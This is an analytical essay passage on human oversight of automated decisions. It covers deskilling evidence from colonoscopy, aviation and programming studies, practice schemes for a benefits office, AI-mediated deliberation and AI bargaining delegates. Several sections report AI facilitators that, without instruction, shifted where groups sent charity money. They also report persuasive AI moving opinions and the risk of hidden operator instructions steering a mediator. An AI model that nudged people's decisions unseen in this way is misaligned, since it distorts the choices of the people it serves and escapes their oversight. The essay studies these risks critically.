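A law that makes officials read every refusal doesn't ensure that they can recognise a bad one. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation takes away the practice people need to supervise it. Engineers automate a chemical plant because they think the operators are slow and unreliable, then leave those same operators to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Operators who only watch get no practice at running the plant, yet they need more skill than before, because something has usually gone wrong when they have to take over.

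Bainbridge added that people develop knowledge only through use and feedback, and recall it easily only if they use it often. The first people to supervise an automated plant had once run it by hand, but their successors would lack that experience, however much classroom teaching they got. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training.

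Her paper presents an argument without experiments and covers three effects. An official at the benefits office who used to decide claims and now only confirms proposals may lose the skill. A recruit who joins after the software arrives may never acquire it. An official who could still spot a bad refusal may no longer be looking for one. Practice might help the first and teaching the second, but the third needs a reason to pay attention. The testers who let more and more dangerous commands through within a single session had little time to lose any skill, so inattention is the more likely explanation.

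### Colonoscopies in Poland and Norway

The best-known evidence that experienced people get worse comes from four Polish clinics. In late 2021 they introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

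The study was observational, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. Patients in the second period were younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31 per cent lower. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation and longer-term trends among the remaining explanations. The study's researchers told The Hospitalist that the fall was larger in clinics with higher starting rates, but the same pattern would be expected if those rates had been high by chance and then returned to normal.

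Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so the growths they missed may have been mostly less dangerous ones. But advanced adenomas are rare, and the data are compatible with a rise or fall of almost half in their detection rate.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The table shows the share of examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

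| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last phases. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), so a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 looks unlikely, although the two studies counted different things. The result for the less experienced doctors is weaker because three of them did only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not fall after AI was introduced, but the doctors may have improved over that time anyway.

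The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the AI is gone. If it does, the Polish doctors had probably got used to waiting for the marker rather than forgotten how to find adenomas. An earlier eye-tracking study, which both teams cite, found that doctors' eyes travel less across the screen when software marks the polyps. Recovery after the AI is gone would not help the benefits office, where the software is always on.

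### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

People in aviation have worried about this for longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could mostly still read the instruments and handle the controls, though only two practised even occasionally with all the aids off. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. When the computer that tracks the route was unavailable, only one of the 16 flew an arrival, an approach and an aborted landing without a significant navigation error.

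The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the warnings. When the altimeter lagged, every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but 12 still strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, including all five who never checked the other altimeters. Supervisors evidently need to be able to work out what to do about a fault as well as notice it.

Nobody had tested these pilots before they came to rely on automation, so the study can't show how much skill they had lost. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). This suggests that supervisors who follow what the automation is doing keep more of their skill, but it could also mean that more attentive pilots are better pilots.

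*Flying the Needles* (2016), which tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual landing approach, is less reassuring about manual flying skills. Long-haul pilots, who make few flights a month and use automation heavily, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, and a pilot can become less precise without making errors that large.

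### Learning with the answer at hand

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial from Anthropic in which 52 programmers completed two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half had a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, and the gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. They were not significantly faster at the tasks either, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves, which is probably how they learned.

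More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, so the trial concerns anyone who has to learn something new at work, not just juniors. An official has to do this when benefit rules change, for example. Participants took the quiz straight after the tasks, so it doesn't show whether the gap would last.

Much simpler tasks produced a similar result. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people a series of fraction problems and some of them an AI assistant, which was then removed without warning. In the better-controlled of two experiments on fractions, with 585 participants, those who had used AI solved 71 per cent of the last three problems, compared with 77 per cent for the others. An earlier experiment found a larger gap, 57 against 74 per cent, but its rules for excluding people probably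 left more weak participants in the AI group.

Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget how to do fractions, so the AI users had either missed some practice or stopped trying as hard. They skipped more problems in both experiments, which suggests they were trying less hard, but the difference was significant only in the first. Their pay didn't depend on their answers, so people with more at stake might have persisted.

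By contrast, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who learned colonoscopy with AI did better in their later examinations than those who trained conventionally. The study looked back at only six doctors, so individual talent could explain the result. But colonoscopy could plausibly differ from programming because software that marks a polyp gives the trainee an example to learn from and still leaves her to steer the camera and decide what to do, whereas an assistant that writes the code does the exercise for her.

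### Five ways to keep people in practice

Researchers and regulators have several countermeasures, and the evidence for them is uneven. The times for the benefits office again assume that deciding a claim takes 24 minutes and checking one takes six.

| Countermeasure | Evidence on skill | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled work without AI | Recent practice predicts how well pilots fly by hand; Polish doctors' detection fell even though they did 47% of examinations without AI | 24 minutes a claim |
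| Deciding before seeing the AI's answer | The colonoscopy, flying and programming studies did not test it | 24 minutes a claim instead of 6 |
| Planted errors | Those studies did not test it | 6 minutes a planted file |
| Simulators | Pilots who had practised instrument faults handled three of them no better | 24 minutes a past claim |
| AI that tutors | Programmers who asked only about concepts scored 65% on the quiz, and those who had the AI write everything scored 39% | 22 minutes for the programming tasks instead of 19.5 |

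**Scheduled work without AI** is the most direct remedy. Bainbridge proposed that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, and according to Inside Science, some airlines encourage pilots to switch off the autopilot from time to time. At one plant Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. But at the Polish clinics, doing nearly half of the work without AI did not prevent the fall in detection, if that fall was real, perhaps because the doctors carried over habits of attention from their work with AI.

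An official who **decides before seeing the AI's answer** gets practice and finds out immediately whether the AI agrees, without waiting months for feedback from an appeal. But she may treat the AI's answer as correct and learn its mistakes, so a second person needs to settle at least some of the disagreements.

**Planted errors** do more to maintain attention than skill. At airports, software inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags and notifies the screener straight afterwards that the image was a test. Screeners therefore see weapons regularly, although real ones are very rare. The benefits office could do the same with wrong proposals, withdrawing them before they took effect. Ten planted files would take an official an hour to check. If she normally catches half of all mistakes, she has only a 1 per cent chance of catching fewer than two of the ten. If she has stopped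 reading and catches one in twenty, that chance rises to 91 per cent.

Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling officials immediately which errors were planted should limit this loss of trust, since they can then judge the software by its real mistakes. Officials might also learn to recognise the usual planted errors and miss all others, so the office would have to keep inventing new kinds.

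**Simulators** let people practise handling failures that are too dangerous or too rare to wait for. They can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge recommended using them to teach general strategies. The pilots' results support her. Casner and colleagues suspect that practice with instrument faults didn't help because airlines rehearse a few familiar ones. For a benefits office, a simulator could be little more than an archive of old claims whose correct outcome is known. Officials would get immediate feedback, and their mistakes wouldn't harm any claimants.

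**AI that tutors** gives hints or explanations and leaves the answer to the learner. The table compares very small groups (seven programmers and four), and the participants chose how to use the assistant, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions. Participants also chose how to use the AI in the fractions experiment, where people who said they mostly asked for hints later solved 76 per cent of the problems and those who asked for answers solved 65 per cent. A trial with high-school students by Bastani and colleagues provides better evidence. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, practising maths with GPT-4 lowered the students' later unaided performance, and a tutoring version partly prevented the harm.

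### One claim in twenty

Suppose the benefits office has people decide a random 5 per cent of its claims without seeing the software's answer. (The figures are again illustrative.) That makes 500 claims a week, or 200 hours of work, but the two remaining officials have only 80 hours between them. Ten officials would each decide 50 claims a week, which would take half their time and leave the other half for 2,000 six-minute checks in total.

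To find out whether the officials are getting worse, the office has to know which of their decisions were wrong. Having a second official decide all 500 claims again would double the cost. A cheaper method is to have the software decide the same claims without showing the officials its decisions, then re-examine only the claims on which they disagree. If officials get 6 per cent of claims wrong, as they did before AI, and the software gets 4 per cent wrong, they will disagree on at most 50 claims a week. Resolving these disagreements takes another 20 hours and doesn't reveal mistakes that both make.

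How soon the office would notice a decline depends on the number of claims. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from p₀ to p₁, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, it needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

claims. For a rise from 6 to 8 per cent, n is about 1,200. Ten officials together would reach that number in two and a half weeks, so the office could detect a general decline quickly. For any one of them it would take 24 weeks. If the office kept only its two officials and each spent one day a week on 20 unaided claims, it would need 30 weeks to detect a decline in the pair and more than a year to detect it in either of them.

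This arrangement wouldn't harm the claimants whose files officials use for practice. Since payments wait two days anyway, a second official could settle the disagreements before any letter goes out. If she always settled them correctly, and the software's mistakes were unrelated to the officials', only one or two of the 500 decisions would stay wrong, compared with 20 if the software had decided alone. This would be harder in a hospital, because a doctor can't easily repeat a colonoscopy to see whether the software would have found more.

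The office would still lose money. About 19 corrections a week, at the earlier figure of 100 each, are worth about 1,900 to it, while 220 hours of officials' time cost 5,500. A contractor competing for the work would drop the practice unless the contract or the law required it.

### Which skills can go

People have given up many skills without regret. Few accountants can still add long columns in their heads, and nobody thinks the accounts are worse for it. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) make this case for medicine in a letter with the same title as the Polish study. They describe what happened in Poland as "skill reallocation", in which doctors spend less time practising what a reliable tool does and more on other tasks, and they compare the software to calculators and autopilot. They think this becomes unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need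 if the tool is absent or misleading. They recommend regular practice without AI and separate audits of performance with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their own study could only generate hypotheses, and asked for proper trials.

The comparison with calculators is useful because it shows which safeguards have to stay when people delegate work. An accountant who can't multiply in her head can still see that a monthly electricity bill of four million must be wrong. If her calculator breaks, she can buy one from a different manufacturer. The benefits office can't rely on either safeguard, because a wrongful refusal looks much like a correct one to someone who doesn't know the rules, and a replacement system may run on the same model.

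To notice an error, officials have to know roughly what a right decision looks like. They must be able to read a medical report, recognise that a document is missing and tell which rule applies, but they don't need to draft letters well or calculate payments by hand. Similarly, Shen and Tamkin expect that in programming, understanding code and finding errors in it will matter more than remembering the exact form of commands. Unfortunately, the skills supervisors need seem to be the fragile ones. The pilots kept their hand skills better than their ability to navigate and diagnose faults, and the programmers with AI fell furthest behind in finding errors.

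Officials also need to see ordinary claims, which is one reason to choose the practice claims at random. If the software escalates only doubtful claims, officials never learn what a normal file looks like, and they may miss a mistake in a file that the software classifies as routine.

Taking the work back requires more than supervising it, because the office needs enough people who know the whole procedure, including the payment calculations that a supervisor could forget. If the software failed, ten practised officials could decide 1,000 claims a week, a tenth of the total, so the office would have to begin with the most urgent. They could also train others. If a practised official can train three recruits in six months, and those recruits can then train more, an office that starts with ten officials would have 40 after six months and 160 after a year. An office that starts with two would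 have only 32 after a year and would need another six months to reach the hundred required to decide all the claims, while an office with none would have nobody to train recruits.

RAND's proposed tests of reversibility would show whether such a reserve works in practice. The tests should involve several agencies, because they may need their reserves at the same time. In the earlier example, 15,000 of the region's weekly decisions relied on model A. If the maker withdrew the model, and each of the three agencies had ten practised officials who needed 24 minutes a decision, those officials could handle 3,000 of the decisions a week.

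### Who trains the juniors?

Skilled people held in reserve eventually retire, so an office has to train replacements. Officials used to learn by deciding simple claims under supervision, which added little cost because somebody had to decide those claims anyway. Once software decides them for almost nothing, a trainee produces little of value for her first year or so. The office must then pay her salary and part of her supervisor's to teach her a skill she can take to another employer.

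In the 1960s, Gary Becker set out what is now economists' standard account of who pays for training in skills of this kind. Employers won't pay, because a rival can hire away the trained worker, so trainees pay by accepting low wages while they learn. This works as long as a trainee's output is worth at least a low wage. If it is worth almost nothing, she would have to work for free or pay tuition, and few people can afford to do that for a job that may not exist in ten years.

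Training need not cost much. To keep ten officials who each stay for 20 years, the office has to train one person every two years. If the training takes a year and costs 60,000, including the supervisor's time, it comes to 30,000 a year, or about 0.06 per claim, compared with 2.50 for a single six-minute check. But any one agency or contractor can save even this small amount by hiring people whom others have trained, and if they all do so, there will soon be nobody to hire.

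A levy on every agency that automates such decisions would remove that temptation, and so would a contract that requires the supplier to keep a certain number of trainees. Medicine already has a similar arrangement in the United States, where the public insurer Medicare pays hospitals part of the cost of training junior doctors. Trainees would also need real claims to decide. They could take some of the 500 unaided claims a week, with an experienced official reviewing each one. The software could explain rules and ask questions without giving its answer.

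## AI that helps groups reach decisions

Practised officials can catch a wrong refusal, but ministers, legislators and the public decide what the benefit rules should be, and they are slow. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the American rules for allocating donated kidneys. Patients and others objected that the old rules were unfair. Doctors and patient groups both praised the ten-variable formula that replaced them, but it took 20 years and many rounds of public consultation to produce.

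An agency that needs 20 years to agree on a rule will fall behind one whose software can revise the rule overnight. If AI could help people reach a considered decision in days, institutions would have less reason to stop consulting them. Faster decisions would address only one of the pressures that Kulveit and colleagues describe. An institution that no longer depends on people's work or taxes could ignore their decisions, however quickly they reached them.

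Speed is only one difficulty. The political scientist James Fishkin argues that democratic procedures struggle to combine equal voices, mass participation and careful thought. A referendum provides equal voices and mass participation. A citizens' assembly, in which a small random sample of the public discusses an issue at length, provides equal voices and careful thought.

### The Habermas Machine

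The founding experiment is Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. The researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, named their system after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would agree.

Each member of a group, typically of five, privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible "group statements", for example 32. A second model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the drafts. The system then combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election using the Schulze method, a ranked voting rule under which near-identical drafts don't split the vote.

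The group members rank the system's drafts, and each writes a private critique of the winner. The system uses the critiques to write and select new drafts, which the members also rank. They then choose between the first winner and the winner of the second ranking. The whole round takes about 15 minutes.

In all, 5,734 people in the UK took part in the experiments. To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 439 people in 75 groups and trained one member of each group to write statements, with a bonus for each one the group preferred. The other members preferred the system's statement to the mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The mediators weren't professionals, and in this comparison neither they nor the system could revise a statement after criticism. Outside raters found the system's statements clearer and more informative, but they found no significant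 difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority view.

Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of an issue. This gap rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person moving from the minority to the majority raises the gap by 40 points, so the average change equals one such move in every five groups. The share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent in the first of three main sets of groups, and the other two showed similar shifts.

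Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement didn't change. Mediation therefore seems to increase agreement in a way that hearing other views alone doesn't. The mediator may not need to be an AI, since an exploratory analysis found that groups converged about as much on the questions where the human mediator's statement had won. The main arguments for the system are cost and speed, because it writes a statement in seconds and a person needs several minutes.

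The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population. In three weekly one-hour sessions, small groups discussed the same nine questions, without the expert testimony that real assemblies hear. On five questions, the groups tended to move in the same direction. For example, support for having fewer people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent. Views on Brexit didn't change.

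That assembly took 600 hours of participants' time, or about 67 hours per question. At the benefits office, checking one week's claims takes 1,000 hours, even at six minutes per claim. Two hundred claimants could therefore debate a rule that governs every future claim in about a fifteenth of the time needed to check one week of claims decided under it. If people can keep only a little influence, setting rules is a good way to use it.

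Further time savings will be harder to find. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI speeds up the mediator's work, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. A faster model would therefore barely shorten a 15-minute round.

### Several statements instead of one

According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argued in 2025 that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never wanted discussion steered towards consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair.

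A different approach is to report several positions, each in proportion to its support. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, developed a method with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose nine people advise the benefits office on how to handle refusals, and the office wants three statements that represent them. Four want an official to read every refusal, two care only about medical cases, and three want quick decisions. They rate statements from 0 to 6. (The example is an illustration and does not come from Fish and colleagues.)

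| Statement | Four who want full review | Two who want medical review | Three who want speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An official should read every refusal | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| An official should read refusals that depend on medical evidence | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Software should decide at once, and claimants can appeal | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Decisions should be fair and quick | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The outcome depends heavily on the method. If the office wants one statement that nobody dislikes, it gets "fair and quick", which is uninformative. A ranked vote under the Schulze method chooses medical review, which beats each of the others head to head, though a third of the group rates it only 2. Taking the three statements with the highest total ratings leaves out speed.

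Fish and colleagues' process assigns each statement to an equal share of the people, in this case three. It looks for a statement that some three people all rate as highly as possible, assigns it to them, sets them aside and repeats. It first assigns full review to three of its four supporters, then speed to its three supporters. The remaining three people are the fourth supporter of full review and the two who want medical review. The best statement for them is medical review, which they rate 4, 6 and 6. The final list is full review, speed and medical review, and everyone rates their assigned statement at least 4.

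The guarantee is called balanced justified representation. Let n be the number of people, k the number of statements, uᵢ(α) person i's rating of statement α, and ω(i) the statement assigned to that person. A list passes if there is an equal assignment for which no group S, statement α and rating θ satisfy

$$|S| \ge \frac{n}{k}, \qquad u_i(\alpha) \ge \theta > u_i(\omega(i)) \ \text{ for every } i \in S$$

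The guarantee means that if a group is large enough to deserve a statement, and none of its members reached a given level of satisfaction, then no other statement would have lifted all of them above that level. The supporter of full review who got the medical statement would prefer another, but she would have a claim only if two other people were equally dissatisfied. The guarantee covers every statement anyone could write, not just those on a ballot.

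The process searches through all possible statements by sending a language model two kinds of query. A discriminative query asks how a particular person would rate a particular statement. A generative query asks for the statement that a given number of people in a set would rate as highly as possible. Fish and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds if the answers are perfect, then measure how good the answers are.

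GPT-4o's predicted ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on the seven-point scale. It put pairs of differing ratings in the right order 86.7 per cent of the time. It was worse at working out which people could agree with each other, so the researchers used a clustering algorithm to find like-minded people and had the model write a statement for them.

Large populations are also a problem because a model can read only a limited number of opinions at once. If three statements must represent a city of 9,000 people, and the model can read at most 2,000 people's views at a time, no process of this kind can guarantee representation in every case. But the cases where it fails are contrived. If people's opinions have enough structure, such as a few underlying political divisions, a random sample is very likely to be enough, and the sample size needed doesn't depend on the city's population.

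In a pilot, the method condensed 100 Americans' opinions on abortion policy into five statements. The researchers then matched 100 new people to the statements, 20 to each. Eighty-four said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", the top two of seven ratings, and only one gave a rating below "well". This is impressive for such a divisive subject, but the participants did not have to reach a decision.

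In *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) call that earlier implementation largely a proof of concept. Their version allows for model errors, and its guarantee weakens gradually as the errors grow. It also limits the total length of the list. If nine people hold one view and one holds the opposite, a weaker rule would accept a list with ten words for each side, which would make the group look evenly split. With a 100-word limit, the balanced rule requires 90 words for the majority's view. On drug reviews and an online discussion of city improvements, their system produced more representative lists than four simpler methods.

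### A plan for Bowling Green

The online discussion came from Polis, a platform where people submit short statements and vote on each other's. Boehmer and colleagues note that governments in Taiwan and Australia have used it for national policy. Polis mainly groups and selects participants' own statements.

The largest use of newer tools was in Bowling Green, Kentucky, in 2025. PBS reported that over 33 days, nearly 8,000 residents, about a tenth of the city, proposed ideas for its future and cast more than a million votes on them. The county then analysed 3,940 distinct ideas with Sensemaker, a tool that Google's Jigsaw unit built on Google's Gemini models. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* claims that this saved 28 days of work, and that 83 per cent of residents surveyed expected the AI-generated report to lead to a better plan.

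The exercise's effect on the plan is harder to establish. In Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?*, Doug Gorman, the head of the county government, singled out riverfront redevelopment, which had more than 80 per cent support, but he didn't identify anything that the county would now do differently. By April 2026 the analysis was a starting point for the committees drafting the area's plan for 2050, but the committees will still make the choices. WNKY's *What Could BG Be results spark national conversation, 'We the People' project* reports that the exercise has also inspired a national project called "We the People".

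*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 people in Germany. Participants were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If sceptics stay away, the remaining group may agree more easily but represent the public less well.

### Five minutes and a charity budget

Researchers at Google DeepMind have since tested AI facilitators on decisions about real money. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) put 879 people into groups of three. In each of three rounds, a group spent five minutes discussing how to divide a budget among three charities. The groups' choices determined how $7,200 was split among nine charities, and groups that agreed more had more weight.

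The larger of the two studies, with 675 people, compared rounds without a facilitator to rounds with one of two AI facilitators. One facilitator mainly summarised. The other followed a list of principles and stepped in when, for example, the group agreed too early or gave no reasons.

Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement. This doesn't contradict the Habermas Machine results, because the task was different and most groups were already close to full agreement. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. In the transcripts, however, messages were spread about as unevenly among each group's three members as before.

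The facilitators did affect where the money went. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the principles-based facilitator than without one, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. Nobody had told the facilitators to favour or oppose any charity. Parisi and colleagues think the facilitators repeated unusual splits that one member had proposed, which made those splits seem more reasonable. The analysis was exploratory, so other researchers should repeat it before anyone relies on the exact figures.

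This effect appears only in the average over many groups, so no single group could have noticed it. Agencies that used the same facilitator for their public consultations could all lean the same way without knowing it, like the appeals boards that shared a model.

### The mediator's own influence

A mediator that drafts the options also has agenda control. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), which describes the data from the virtual assembly, reports that each group was shown four statements. If a system writes 32 drafts and shows four, the group can't choose any of the other 28. The simulated election is supposed to pick drafts the group would like, but the group has only the model's predictions to rely on. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) compares the algorithms that govern "who says what when" to a parliament's rules of order,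 but parliaments write those rules themselves.

Agreement can also rise because the mediator has removed whatever people disagreed about. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that language models' summaries of public comments tend to under-represent minority positions. The Habermas Machine did better. Minorities made up 29 per cent of the divided groups on average, and the first statements gave their opinions a weight of 0.29, which rose to 0.36 after the critiques. However, this measure places each text on a single scale from disagreement to agreement, so it can't show whether a statement keeps a minority's reasons or only a milder version of its conclusion.

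Groups in the virtual assembly may have shifted in parallel because they found the same arguments convincing, or because the same AI mediator nudged them all in one direction. Tessler and colleagues tested whether groups moved towards a position more often when the system's statements leaned that way, and found no significant link. However, the estimate was positive and too imprecise to rule out a modest effect.

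*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how far AI can shift people's opinions when it is used to persuade them, in four experiments with 6,923 people. Participants rated a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and rated it again. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to different groups of human persuaders. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

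Unlike a mediator, these systems were instructed to persuade. The Habermas Machine also sends everyone in a group the same statements, which leaves less room than a private chat to tailor arguments to each person. But the experiments show what the operator of a chat-based mediator could do by changing its instructions, which participants would probably never see.

### Safeguards and their results

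The evidence is strongest for the critique round. Participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 64 to 68 per cent of the time. To check whether people just favoured a version they had worked on, Tessler and colleagues also showed 245 people revisions by a system that had never received their critiques. These people ranked the revisions that used their critiques higher.

In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI systems also lost their advantage over specially coached debaters when the researchers limited them to about 51 words per message and slowed them to about a minute and a half per message. Without these limits, they wrote 294 words per message almost instantly. A mediator that writes one statement per round could work under such limits without much delay. But the limits would probably not have prevented the shift in donations, because the principles-based facilitator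 wrote fewer words than the summarising one and moved more money away from the Global Fund for Women. Its written principles, which were meant to guard against faults such as overconfidence and false neutrality, didn't prevent the shift either.

Another safeguard is to have the AI draft nothing. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) compares algorithms that select a representative set of opinions in participants' own words. This prevents a model from introducing a new framing, although whoever chooses the algorithm still decides what counts as representative. Under one popular standard, a list of seven opinions can qualify as representative because of just two widely shared ones, whatever the other five are. This approach also can't produce a compromise that nobody had thought of.

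The appeals board's two checks on agenda control would also work at the benefits office. Any participant could add a statement to the ballot, and the office could leave a random tenth of its groups without an AI mediator to see whether those groups reach different conclusions.

### More agreement or more influence?

None of these studies shows that AI mediation gave people more influence over what an institution did. Tessler and colleagues measured endorsement and agreement, and no public decision depended on the results. Fish and colleagues measured whether people felt represented. The published figures from Bowling Green cover participation, time saved and expectations. Parisi and colleagues did measure a real outcome, but the influence they detected came from the facilitator.

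The Habermas Machine can process the same discussion twice, so a researcher could replace one participant's opinion with its opposite and see how much the winning statement changes. Repeating this for every participant would show how much each person's opinion affects the statement, and whether people who write badly or hold rare views have less influence. The tests would cost almost nothing, and an agency could publish the results for every consultation.

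But this would measure influence over a statement, which the minister can still ignore. To measure influence over decisions, researchers would need similar agencies, some chosen at random to use AI mediation when they revise a rule. They would record beforehand what the participants wanted and compare it with the rule each agency adopted. If mediation works as its supporters hope, the agencies that use it should adopt rules closer to what participants wanted, and adopt them sooner.

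Competition wouldn't stop an agency from using an AI mediator, because the mediator is far cheaper than the consultations it replaces. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that each additional participant adds little to the cost. But consulting nobody is even cheaper, and a contractor that lets its software revise the rules will always be faster than one that spends three weeks consulting 200 claimants. Even the contractor that consults them doesn't have to do what they say. Unless the law makes the agency adopt the claimants' proposal or explain in public why it won't, people could be consulted more often without gaining any more power to change the rules.

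## AI delegates that vote or bargain for a person

An AI delegate would act for one person all the time, at the speed of the software it deals with, whereas a consultation reaches people only when an institution decides to ask them. A claimant's delegate could read a refusal from the benefits office as soon as it arrived, object before it took effect two days later, and respond to every proposed change in the rules. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, envisages AI agents negotiating cheaply as "our faithful representatives".

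### Bargaining that costs almost nothing

Seb Krier makes the most ambitious proposal for AI delegates in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), an essay he wrote in a personal capacity while leading a policy team at Google DeepMind. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were cheap, a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict privately. In practice, finding the other party, agreeing on terms and enforcing them usually costs more than the deal is worth, so governments set one rule for everyone. Krier thinks AI agents could remove most of that cost.

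In one of his examples, a delivery truck's agent has to pay a "clean air fee" to use a street where a child has asthma. Suppose, for illustration, that using the street saves the delivery firm 6 compared with a detour, and the child's mother would accept the fumes for 4. If she has the right to keep trucks out, any fee between 4 and 6 leaves both sides better off, and a fee of 5 gives each a gain of 1. If two people whose time is worth 25 an hour each spent ten minutes agreeing on that fee, their time would cost more than 8, which exceeds the combined gain of 2, whereas two agents could agree on it for a fraction of a penny.

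If the firm has the right to drive through, the truck still uses the street, because the mother would have to pay at least 6 to stop it. She is then 4 worse off instead of 1 better off. Suppose instead that the fumes do 8 worth of harm, but she can afford to pay only 3. The truck takes the detour if she has the right to keep trucks out, and drives past her house if she doesn't. Krier accepts that wealth and starting rights affect the result, and he wants democratic politics to decide who starts with which rights. He suggests that delegates could help with that decision too, in negotiations that give everyone equal weight regardless of money.

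Larger groups have a holdout problem, because any one homeowner can block a development by asking for an absurd price. Krier proposes that each homeowner privately state the lowest price they would accept, and that software combine these into one offer at a common price. He argues that nobody would then gain by exaggerating, but this depends on how the software sets the price. Suppose three owners would accept 10, 20 and 30, the developer would pay up to 120 in total, and every owner gets the highest price stated. Each gets 30 if all are honest, but the third owner could claim 38 and gain 8, because the total of 114 is still within the developer's limit. Krier also suggests taxing owners on the price they state, which would discourage exaggeration.

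Making negotiation easier can't prevent every missed deal. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation of an item, and a worthwhile deal may or may not exist, no voluntary procedure without an outside subsidy can guarantee that every worthwhile deal happens.

For cumulative delegation, the coalitions are probably the most valuable part of the proposal. Krier imagines the agents of 10,000 residents joining together almost instantly to name one price for a factory's pollution. Claimants' delegates could likewise join together and all appeal against an unfair rule on the same day. That would partly replace the resistance that a hundred officials once offered, and delegates could also appeal together against rules at the housing agency and the tax authority. However, if most of the delegates ran on one company's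 model, that company could stop the appeal by itself.

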